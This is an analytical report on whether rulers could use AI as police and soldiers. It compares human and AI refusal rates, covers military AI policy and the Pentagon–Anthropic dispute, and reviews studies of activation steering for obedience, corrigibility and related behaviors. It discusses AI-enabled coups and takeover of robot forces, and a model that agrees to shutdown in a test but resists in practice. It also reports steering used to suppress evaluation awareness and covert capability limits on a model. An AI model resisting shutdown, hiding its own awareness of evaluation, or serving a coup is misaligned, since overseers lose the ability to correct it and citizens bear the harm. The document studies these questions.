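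Aviation also relies on monitoring and correction after approval. Pilots report incidents, investigators study them, and regulators can ground a fleet. A government could try this with AI police, but some failures by a coercive force could destroy the means of correcting them. If the police join a coup, there may be no regulator left to withdraw their approval. A ruler might also suppress reports of abuse, or regard the abuse as good service. Even in normal conditions, Littlewood and Strigini note, military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones because commanders will accept more risk of malfunction for better protection against an enemy.

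The aircraft comparison works better for AI that is only one part of a limited system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should focus on using AI safely instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. Richard and colleagues likewise think that testers could support narrow claims about military agents if the methods mature. Such a claim might cover one defined mission, with separate software enforcing limits on the agent's actions and an expiry date on the approval. That might be enough for a system that flags suspicious vehicles at a border crossing and leaves every decision to an officer. A ruler who wanted to replace the officers throughout a country would need a much broader claim, and Richard and colleagues found that the documented record doesn't support such claims.

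## The view that an AI enforcer need only be more obedient than a human one

On this view, a ruler would choose between AI and human enforcers by comparing how often each was likely to disobey, so an AI would not need to obey in every possible situation. No army or police force has ever guaranteed obedience. Soldiers desert, officials leak documents and guards take bribes, but rulers keep employing them because they have nobody else.

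Forethought notes that leaders also have to earn and then maintain the loyalty of their human personnel. This takes money and attention, and it limits what a ruler can ask for. Davidson told AXRP that a leader dismantling a democracy from within usually has to offer supporters a plausible ideology, which makes a completely brazen seizure of power difficult. AI might not need such persuasion. Developers could also try to retrain a model that refused an order, whereas a regiment that has mutinied remains a danger.

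Whether switching from human enforcers to AI would be an easy decision depends on how often people really refuse orders, and on whether the AI's refusals would come one at a time or all together. If people disobeyed one order in ten and AI disobeyed one in a hundred, the decision might look easy judged by those rates alone.

### How often people refuse

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. They counted security forces as defecting only if there was a large-scale breakdown in carrying out the government's orders, so ordinary desertion didn't qualify. Security forces defected in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

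Among nonviolent campaigns, defections were associated with a 46-fold increase in the odds of success relative to failure. If the odds were one to ten without defections, they would be between four and five to one with them. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish cause because it doesn't track the order of events, so soldiers may abandon a government because it is already losing. The estimate is also based on only 94 campaigns, and the data probably leave out many movements that governments crushed early, while soldiers still obeyed.

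These figures partly support the view, since defeated governments faced mass disobedience often enough for any ruler to fear it. But nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without it, so perfectly obedient soldiers might not have saved those governments. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and officials can withdraw their support even when the troops don't, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. The data also don't give a rate of refusal per order, which a comparison with AI requires.

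The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is a well-known example of such a breakdown. Senior officials, among them the defense minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a large crowd around it. The plotters prepared a night assault, in which Alpha Group, a KGB commando unit, was supposed to play a leading part. Its officers decided against attacking, several army commanders also held back, and the coup collapsed the next day. Participants later disagreed about who had refused and whether anyone had given a final order, and after Yeltsin's victory they had reason to exaggerate their defiance.

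A refusal can also fail to stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, declined to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors removed him, a court later sent him to prison, and his army took part in the crackdown under other officers.

Laboratory experiments come closer to measuring a rate per person. In Stanley Milgram's first obedience study, published in 1963, an experimenter told each of 40 men to shock another man each time he answered a question wrongly, and to keep raising the voltage. The other man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. Twenty-six of the 40, or 65%, continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

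Milgram then varied the situation, and obedience changed greatly. When the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, about a fifth of the participants continued to the end. When two accomplices posing as fellow participants refused to go on, 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, none of the 20 participants did. The psychologists Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry later pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and put the overall obedience rate at 43.6%.

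Replications have found similar levels of compliance, though they stopped much earlier for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger reported in 2009 that 70% of his 40 participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the version of Milgram's experiment that he copied. In a Polish study from 2017, 72 of 80 participants pressed all ten switches the researchers asked them to press.

It is less clear that these people were obeying orders. Some of Milgram's participants suspected that the shocks were fake. His assistant Taketo Murata compared them with those who were fully convinced, and in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment the convinced participants gave weaker shocks on average. Burger's experimenter, like Milgram's, had four set prompts for anyone who hesitated. The last prompt, which told participants that they had no other choice, was the most like an order, and everyone who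 heard it refused. Participants may have been willing to help a scientist with his research but unwilling to take commands. Nobody in the laboratory could punish them for stopping, whereas a soldier who refuses may face prison or death.

The human refusal rate that AI would have to beat therefore depends on who gives the order, how close that person is, and what everyone else is doing. A ruler with a well-paid guard that has never faced a serious test might gain very little from an AI system, while a ruler whose officers had begun to waver might accept a fairly unreliable one.

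### Refusing one at a time or all together

Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 people to clear a square, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. About 100 will refuse. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of refusals typically falls from its average, is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so there will nearly always be between 70 and 130 refusals. The ruler can plan for this by sending 1,150 people.

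Now suppose the ruler sends 1,000 copies of one model, with a 99% chance that none of them refuse and a 1% chance that they all do. If they all refuse, sending 150 more copies wouldn't help.

The average number of refusals falls from 100 to 10, but which force is better depends on how many enforcers the job takes. If it takes 950, the human force will almost never be large enough, while the AI force will be large enough 99% of the time. If it takes 800, the human force will almost always be large enough, but the AI force will still fall short 1% of the time. A ruler who gave such an order 69 times, with the same 1% risk each time, would have about an even chance of losing the whole force at least once.

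This is a good reason to prefer people, but it assumes that they decide separately. On AXRP, Davidson described the thesis of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the rest will do. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. They may also gather the senior generals, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. An army that dislikes its government may serve it for years, then abandon it within a day once soldiers expect one another to do so.

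The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows how sensitive such a process can be. Suppose that in a line of 1,000 soldiers, the first will refuse an order regardless of what the others do, the second will refuse after seeing one refusal, the third after seeing two, and so on. All 1,000 will refuse. But if the second soldier is replaced by one who needs to see two refusals, only the first will refuse. The two armies have nearly identical dispositions, and a ruler who interviewed every soldier in both could easily miss the difference.

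A formula covers the cases in between. If n is the size of the force, p the probability that any one member refuses, and ρ the correlation between any two members' refusals (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always go together), then

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Force of 1,000 | p | ρ | Average refusals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People deciding independently | 10% | 0 | 100 | 9.5 |
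| People who influence one another slightly | 10% | 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| Copies that sometimes differ | 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| Copies that always act alike | 1% | 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

If human enforcers' refusals have a correlation of only 0.1, the number of refusals varies almost as widely as it does for the identical copies, and the average is ten times higher. This largely removes the supposed advantage of people failing separately. It is probably the best argument for the view, though the 1% figure is invented and nobody has measured the real one for an AI enforcer.

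Copies of a model needn't always act alike, because they would be in different places and receive different information, and models usually choose their words partly at random. But a single cause, such as a faulty update or an odd phrase in an order sent to all of them, could reach every copy at once, and they might all stop within seconds. A human mutiny usually takes hours or days to spread, which gives a ruler time to replace a general or make concessions.

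One remedy is to use several different models. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from multiple providers, mainly to make coups harder, but the same policy would reduce the risk of a shared failure. It would help less if the providers trained their models on similar data by similar methods.

If many AI systems did nothing in a crisis, that would suit someone seizing power much better than someone defending it. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of a military's AI systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. For a ruler already in office, systems that stopped working in a crisis would be nearly as bad as systems that changed sides.

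### What each role demands

Surveillance analysis, which involves searching messages, recordings and movements for people of interest, is the easiest role to fill. A false alarm wastes an officer's time or gets an innocent person detained, which a ruthless ruler may not much mind. The people being watched try to hide, but they usually can't tell which of their tricks worked. The orders are routine, so developers can test a system on many past cases. Refusal may also be unlikely, because a model that summarizes one phone call at a time may get no information about what the summaries are for. Automating the work could save a lot of labor. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million people.

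Censorship can also work despite mistakes. A system that misjudged 1% of ten million posts a day would make 100,000 mistakes a day, but most of them would only annoy someone. But users adapt to censorship more quickly, because they can see at once whether a post has disappeared and try other wording. Chinese internet users have long replaced banned words with others that sound similar. A censor also has to recognize a scandal on the day it breaks, before anyone has drawn up a list of forbidden terms.

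In policing, one encounter can do a government great harm. In December 2010 a municipal inspector in Tunisia confiscated the goods of a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, who set himself on fire in protest. Within a month the president had fled the country. The inspector hadn't disobeyed anyone. Police also deal at close range with people who lie, provoke them and film the result. Most of their orders are routine, but a few, such as an order to fire on a crowd, are so rare that many officers never receive one.

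Combat is the hardest role, because the enemy devotes large resources to deceiving and disabling whatever it faces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy requires testers to establish that an autonomous weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Each new war also differs from the ones that supplied the training data, and a mistake may kill the ruler's own troops or widen the war.

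An order to shoot peaceful protesters combines the difficulties of policing and combat. Rulers rarely give such an order. It provokes the strongest resistance, and it may not help them even when soldiers obey. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in Dili, in occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. The soldiers did not refuse en masse. A filmmaker recorded the massacre, and Stephan and Chenoweth describe the resulting outrage as the major turning point for the independence movement.

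AI is therefore most likely to outperform people in surveillance and censorship, where an occasional refusal threatens a ruler less. The argument is weakest for the extreme orders where human refusal matters most, because both people and AI have rarely received such orders.

### Military and police use in 2026

Armed forces already use language models for office work and for some of the analysis and planning behind operations. Anthropic has stated that US national security agencies use its model Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that Claude also played some part in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. As of April 2026, however, there was no public evidence that the US military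 was running Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon.

The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. If an operator can watch and stop it, the weapon is human-supervised. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that a person has selected. The directive requires all these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to undergo rigorous hardware and software testing.

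That phrase requires less than it may seem to. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person has to assess the conditions and decide to deploy the weapon, taking account of the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Nobody has to approve each attack. The policy therefore requires a human decision but allows a weapon to do much of the enforcer's work.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In a letter to the secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked what would limit those risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

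Some critics want the rules to cover more than the weapon itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A person may formally approve a strike while relying on software for nearly everything they know about the target. A House version of the annual defense bill would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

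The Pentagon is building a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027. Its mission refers to "unmanned capabilities", a term that includes drones flown by human pilots, so we can't tell from the plan how many decisions the Pentagon intends to hand to AI.

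The directive has never applied to police, and the 2023 version didn't cover the CIA either. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that this version covered only the Defense Department, and that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control.

Police mostly use AI to identify people. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Under a 2024 settlement, the city's officers may not arrest anyone based only on a match. The European Union has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, except for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims. These rules leave arrests to officers, who can still refuse to make them.

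### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked the companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them.

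In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

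The appeals court majority and Anthropic were worried about different failures. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority cited the danger that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. That would be a refusal, possibly shared by every copy of the model. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because a model might try to carry out its task and get it wrong. A buyer who thought only about obedience would miss the risk of such mistakes.

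The dispute also raised the question of who controls a model after a government buys it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that NSPM-11 bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. A ban may deter a company from switching off its product, but it can't stop intruders or prevent the model from refusing an order because of its training.

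### Other ways to fail a ruler

A ruler needs an enforcer to understand an order, be willing to carry it out, and remain under the ruler's control. Suppose a force of identical AI copies acts as one, with a 1% chance of refusing an order, a 4% chance of misreading it, and a 1% chance of falling under an intruder's control. If these risks are independent, the force does what the ruler wants with probability 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 94%. Refusal accounts for only about a sixth of the failures, so comparing refusal rates alone would make the AI look far more reliable than it is.

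People misread orders too. In 1854 the British Light Brigade charged the wrong Russian guns because of an ambiguous message, and suffered terrible losses. But people often question orders that make no sense, and the same independence lets them refuse orders they consider wicked. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning center, correctly reported an apparent American missile attack as a false alarm because he distrusted the computer. A ruler who selected AI purely for obedience could lose this protection against mistakes, though a well-designed system might ask for clarification without refusing a confirmed order.

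Takeover is worse for a ruler than refusal. A ruler loses 1,000 soldiers if they refuse to fight, but if an opponent takes control of 1,000 armed robots, the ruler loses them and also has to fight them. People can change sides too, but an opponent generally has to persuade or bribe them in large numbers, or win over their commanders. With AI enforcers, a single weakness in the model could let an opponent take control of every copy.

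A cautious ruler might keep some human troops in reserve in case the AI failed. There could be fewer of them than before, and they might never have to act. But the ruler would still depend on their loyalty, and would need it most right after the AI stopped obeying.

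## What steering costs in ability and what else it changes

Steering an AI enforcer to obey every order could leave it unable to understand those orders, because the activations that steering alters also carry other information the model is using, including grammar, facts and arithmetic. In small models, researchers have often preserved the abilities they chose in advance to protect, but other abilities and behaviors have changed.

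### Choosing a strength and freezing it

In November 2026, Raj published a search for the strongest steering that a model can tolerate. The search used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. Raj steered seven behaviors: flattery, refusal, fabrication, preference for quick rewards, preference for staying in operation, cooperation with other AI systems, and corrigibility. Corrigibility, the closest of the seven to obedience, means accepting correction, modification or shutdown by the model's operator.

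Raj split the questions on each behavior into three sets, using the first to compute the steering vector and the second to choose the layer and strength, and holding out the third until the end. To choose a layer, Raj tried all of them at a strength of 1 in each direction, then tested nine neighboring layers at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Raj picked the layer where steering could move the behavior furthest, adding together the best results in the two directions, and did not consider ability when choosing.

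Raj limited the steering strength to protect ability on three benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic subjects; ARC-Challenge, which covers school science; and HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the likeliest continuation of an event. Raj chose the strength with the largest effect on the behavior among those whose pessimistic loss stayed within the limit on all three. Zero was always a candidate, so a model stayed unsteered if no other strength was acceptable.

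Suppose that steering at strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 raised corrigibility by 3, 7, 11 and 14 points, and that pessimistic estimates of the ability lost were 0.6, 1.8, 2.9 and 6.2 points. The highest strength within a 1-point limit on that loss would be 0.5. With a limit of either 3 or 5 points, it would be 1.5.

The frozen settings then had to pass on fresh questions, for both behavior and ability, with no second attempt.

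### Results on fresh questions

Four models, seven behaviors and two directions of steering give 56 combinations for each limit.

| Permitted loss | Combinations that used any steering | Passed on fresh questions | Pass rate among those steered | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Under the strictest limit on ability loss, the best permitted steering strength was usually zero, meaning no steering at all. Of the 24 settings that did steer, 23 still changed the behavior on fresh questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 12 of Qwen2.5's 14 combinations passed, compared with only 8 of Mistral's.

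A limit of 1 point is hard to meet even for harmless steering. Suppose steering changed the result on 5% of 1,500 questions, half of them from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The true loss would be zero, but the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.05/1,500), or about 1.1 points, so the setting would fail. Raj acknowledges that the low pass rate may partly reflect this kind of uncertainty. The low rate therefore doesn't prove that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point, but a developer who needed to show a smaller loss would rarely have succeeded.

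The effect on behavior was dependable but modest. Across 109 distinct settings, steering moved the probability of the answer matching the behavior by an average of 12.4 percentage points on fresh questions, almost exactly as much as during selection. A shift of that size would raise the probability a model gives to accepting shutdown from 60% to about 72%, which is far from fixing the disposition. Stronger steering might change behavior more, but with a greater loss of ability.

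### Abilities outside the protected set

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on abilities that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that a model solves by writing out several steps, fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected benchmarks.

This figure is rough because Raj used only 64 problems. Each problem is worth about 1.6 points, so the average fall amounts to six or seven problems. Only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear fall, and the confidence intervals of the other 42 included zero. Averaging over all 56 reduces the noise, but less than it would if each combination had used different problems. Some loss is likely, but its size could be quite different on a larger test.

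Raj also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. It went up by 6.6% on average, and stronger steering tended to raise it more.

Steering may reduce performance more in mathematics than on multiple-choice questions because errors accumulate over a long answer. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and every step has to be right. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish about 82% of such tasks. If steering lowers its accuracy to 99.5% per step, it will finish only 37%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a loss of less than half a point on short questions, which Raj's strictest limit would permit, could make a model unreliable for long tasks such as running a police operation.

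Other methods can reduce ability more. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested feature steering on two sizes of Llama. Accuracy fell from 66% to 46% in the model with 8 billion weights and from 87% to 73% in the one with 70 billion. The answers also became much less coherent, especially in the smaller model. Simple prompting changed the behavior only modestly but left accuracy almost unchanged. These results cover one steering method, one benchmark and one family of models, so the method itself may account for much of the loss.

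If the steering strength is high enough, the text breaks down into repetition or nearly empty replies. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) found that Mistral 7B remained usable at strengths between −2.5 and 2.5, meaning that no more than 20% of its answers were broken. At a strength of 6 in either direction, at least 80% were broken. Because gibberish contains no flattery, a careless evaluator could record the breakdown as a success. The breaking point also depends on the model's architecture, so a developer can't copy a safe strength from one model to another.

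*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) made a wider comparison of several families of steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning, on models of different sizes. Stronger effects on the target behavior generally came with larger unintended ones. Some steering methods that beat prompting on existing benchmarks lost their advantage once the evaluation included broader side effects. Steering vectors learned through training tended to offer a better tradeoff between intended and unintended effects than those computed by simple subtraction, the kind Raj used. Raj's figures may therefore understate what the best steering can do.

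### New subjects and free writing

The intended effect can also shrink when the subject changes. Raj computed one set of flattery vectors from questions about research on language technology and another from questions about politics, then tried each on the other subject. In the nine cases where a vector had clearly worked on its own subject, the median share of the effect that remained on the other was 46.5%. One vector for Llama 2 kept about 6% of its effect, two vectors for other models more than doubled theirs, and one for Mistral pushed the model in the wrong direction.

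Steering for or against fabrication transferred better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it moved the models in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. It remains unclear how far such results extend to other prompts and models, but a change of subject alone sometimes removed most of the effect.

In all these tests the model chose between two answers. Raj also had the models write free-form answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviors. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers from 0 to 4 without being told anything about the steering.

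| Behavior | Steered to reduce it | Unsteered | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Fabrication | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only flattery changed as intended in both directions. Steering toward refusal slightly reduced it, and fabrication rose a little whichever way Raj steered. Llama 3.1 was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it against refusal, and on 5 of 24 when Raj steered it toward fabrication. Raj left these prompts out of the scores, so the table omits some of the worst results. Nobody checked the scores against human ratings.

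Raj didn't include corrigibility in this test. The only evidence that steering can increase it comes from a final set of 68 questions, each asking the model to choose between two written answers. A model that chooses "I would accept being shut down" may still resist when someone tries to shut it down.

### Side effects on other behaviors

Capability benchmarks don't measure whether steering toward one behavior changes another. In an August 2026 study, Ong and colleagues tested this by steering Qwen2.5 7B and two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion weights. They kept the steering weak enough for the text to remain fluent. For each steering vector, they tried five strengths on up to 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to angry complaints. This produced about 128,000 replies from each model, and a separate model scored every reply on 67 behaviors, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. The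 researchers then fitted a straight line to the scores to estimate how much each behavior rose or fell as the steering grew stronger.

Depending on the model, the steering vectors reliably changed 47 or 52 of the 67 behaviors they targeted. These working vectors averaged roughly 22 to 33 statistically significant side effects each, or 33% to 50% of those possible. The median side effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest by more than a full point. In a small check, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular vectors and not from disturbing the model in general.

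The number of side effects depended heavily on which behavior was steered. In the smallest model, steering toward initiative significantly changed 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. Steering often made a model either more expansive, with more explanations and examples, or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Even with this pattern removed, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged.

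Two behaviors can also affect each other in opposite ways. Steering the smallest model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behavior significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Correcting a side effect with a second vector is therefore risky, because the second vector will probably have side effects of its own and may undo the intended effect of the first.

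Steering can disturb safety behavior too. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three small models. They steered refusal, fabrication and bias, then measured changes in behaviors ranging from flattery to moral judgment. They summarized the side effects by squaring each change, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so a rise of 10 points and a fall of 10 points count as a typical change of 10 instead of canceling out.

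All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behavior, a category that includes flattery and needlessly prolonging a conversation, worsened by up to 76%. Steering against fabrication shifted the models' political views unpredictably, by 25% toward the right in one case and 28% toward the left in another. Removing the tendency to refuse harmful requests often worsened their judgments about everyday morality, by up to 26%.

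That last result is relevant to coercive roles because a ruler seeking an obedient enforcer would want a model that refuses less. If the same steering also weakened the model's moral judgment, the model might commit abuses that nobody had ordered. But the experiment involved harmful requests from users, and steering a model to obey a particular commander could have different effects.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, also found that steering small models away from traits such as malice, flattery and fabrication reduced their general ability. Steering during fine-tuning worked better. They added the vector for an unwanted trait while the model learned from flawed examples, so that the examples pushed the weights less toward the trait, and removed the vector afterward. This limited the trait and preserved more of the model's ability. Because it permanently changes the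 weights, this method is closer to a safer kind of training than to a control that developers can adjust later.

Ordinary training has side effects too. Siu and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety weakened a model's safety behavior and that training on human feedback increased flattery. Developers can't avoid side effects by giving up steering, so they need to know which method does the least damage for the same change in behavior.

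### Forecasting side effects

Developers might tolerate side effects if they could predict them. A common way to check for them uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if a new vector has a low similarity to the vector for refusal, a developer might conclude that it won't affect refusal.

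Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity between steering vectors is an unreliable predictor of side effects. Even the best version explained at most 23% of the variation, and a vector's similarity to refusal did not predict how much it would change refusal. This is partly because similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict cases where steering toward A increases B but steering toward B reduces A. Across 1,176 measurements, Raj also found that similarity weakly predicted the direction of a side effect (a rank correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted its size (0.04).

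Ong and colleagues' alternative treats producing a behavior and detecting it as separate things. They trained a linear probe, r, to detect each behavior in a later layer. They also fitted a matrix, W, that estimates how a change in the steered layer will have developed by the time it reaches the later one. Both came from fewer than 2,100 unsteered replies per model. The forecast for a steering vector v is

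forecast side effect = r · (Wv)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results.

Suppose the layers in between change nothing, so that Wv = v. Let thoroughness have the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), and let admitting uncertainty have the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Steering toward thoroughness changes the uncertainty score by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. Steering toward admitting uncertainty changes the thoroughness score by 0 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The two steering vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity would suggest that steering toward one behavior doesn't affect the other.

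The researchers used the new method to flag the tenth of side effects they forecast to be largest. It got the direction right for 68% to 78% of these, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on the cases it flagged, and the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish the two methods. The new method was better at ranking side effects overall, and it can forecast changes in behaviors that nobody has managed to steer.

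The forecasts missed about four-fifths of the largest side effects, which is a serious weakness in a safety check. A developer could find more of them by checking the behaviors that steering tends to change most, regardless of which vector is used. The forecasts can help developers decide what to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace testing.

There is also reason to doubt the scores. A second language model largely agreed with the first, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviors by hand, agreement met the team's preset standard on only four.

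### Whether the effect belongs to the label

Luo and colleagues designed SteerCheck to test whether a vector works for the reason its name suggests. They compared a flattery-reducing vector with 960 other directions. Equal vector lengths wouldn't have made the comparison fair, because a model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

The researchers therefore matched the directions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much steering changes the model's predictions. If p is the probability of each possible next token without steering and q its probability with steering, then

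KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every direction until its divergence on unrelated text was close to 0.1, without looking at its effect on flattery. If an unsteered model is evenly divided between two words, steering that changes the probabilities to about 71% and 29% produces a divergence of 0.1.

Besides the random and label-switched directions, the researchers tested a third set to check whether any push within the eight dimensions where the model's activations vary most would reduce flattery. None of these directions matched the real vector's average effect.

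The random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, so about a quarter of the measured improvement required no information about flattery. Directions with a cosine similarity of around 0.3 to the real vector, more than 70 degrees away from it, achieved about 73% of its effect. Many different directions can apparently reduce flattery, so one direction's success is weak evidence that it represents flattery in particular.

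Raj's controls were more favorable to steering. Across all 109 settings, random and label-switched vectors had average effects close to zero, and the real vector clearly outperformed the label-switched ones in 72.5% of settings. This shows that the vectors capture something about the intended behavior from the examples, but it is harder to establish exactly what.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a vector against flattery helps a model resist users who state something false without making it contradict users who state something true. They scored each of two models with two methods. Steering raised the score for resisting mistaken users in all four cases, but in three of them it lowered the score when the user was right, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed. In those three cases, steering may have made the model contrary instead of truthful.

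The result also depended on the scoring method. Qwen3-14B produced the only good result when the test compared fixed answers, but it failed when people rated its free writing, because its responses to mistaken users didn't clearly improve. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed with fixed answers but passed with free writing. An equivalent test of an obedience vector would give the model the same order from a legitimate commander and from an impostor, and would need more than one scoring method.

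### Steering in Claude Fable 5

The best-known commercial use of steering was meant to make a model less capable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic disclosed in the card that safeguards would make the model less useful for frontier AI development, such as designing the systems that train large models. Anthropic listed prompt changes, steering vectors and an efficient form of fine-tuning as methods. It would not tell users when the safeguards were active, and it estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

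Researchers and developers objected at once. Their main complaint was that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologized the next day and said it would make the safeguards visible. In a statement that Willison quoted, the company said it had hidden them to release the model quickly. A visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see a notice. Customers who reach the model through their own software would instead receive a refusal with a reason.

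This shows that Anthropic considered steering practical enough for a public product, though it named three methods without explaining how much it relied on each. It provides little evidence about whether steering can improve one disposition without damage, because the steering was intended to cause damage. The vector also didn't have to be selective by itself, because other software decided which requests should trigger the safeguards.

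Even with this easier task, early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised two days after the launch. The safeguards that Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress. Anthropic withdrew them because they were secret, so their removal isn't evidence that steering had failed.

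The same document contains a more useful experiment on Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. As part of an audit, Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. It steered every layer at once, but at a strength of only 0.01, where 1 corresponds to the average activation length in the middle layer. Anthropic judged that this did negligible damage to output quality.

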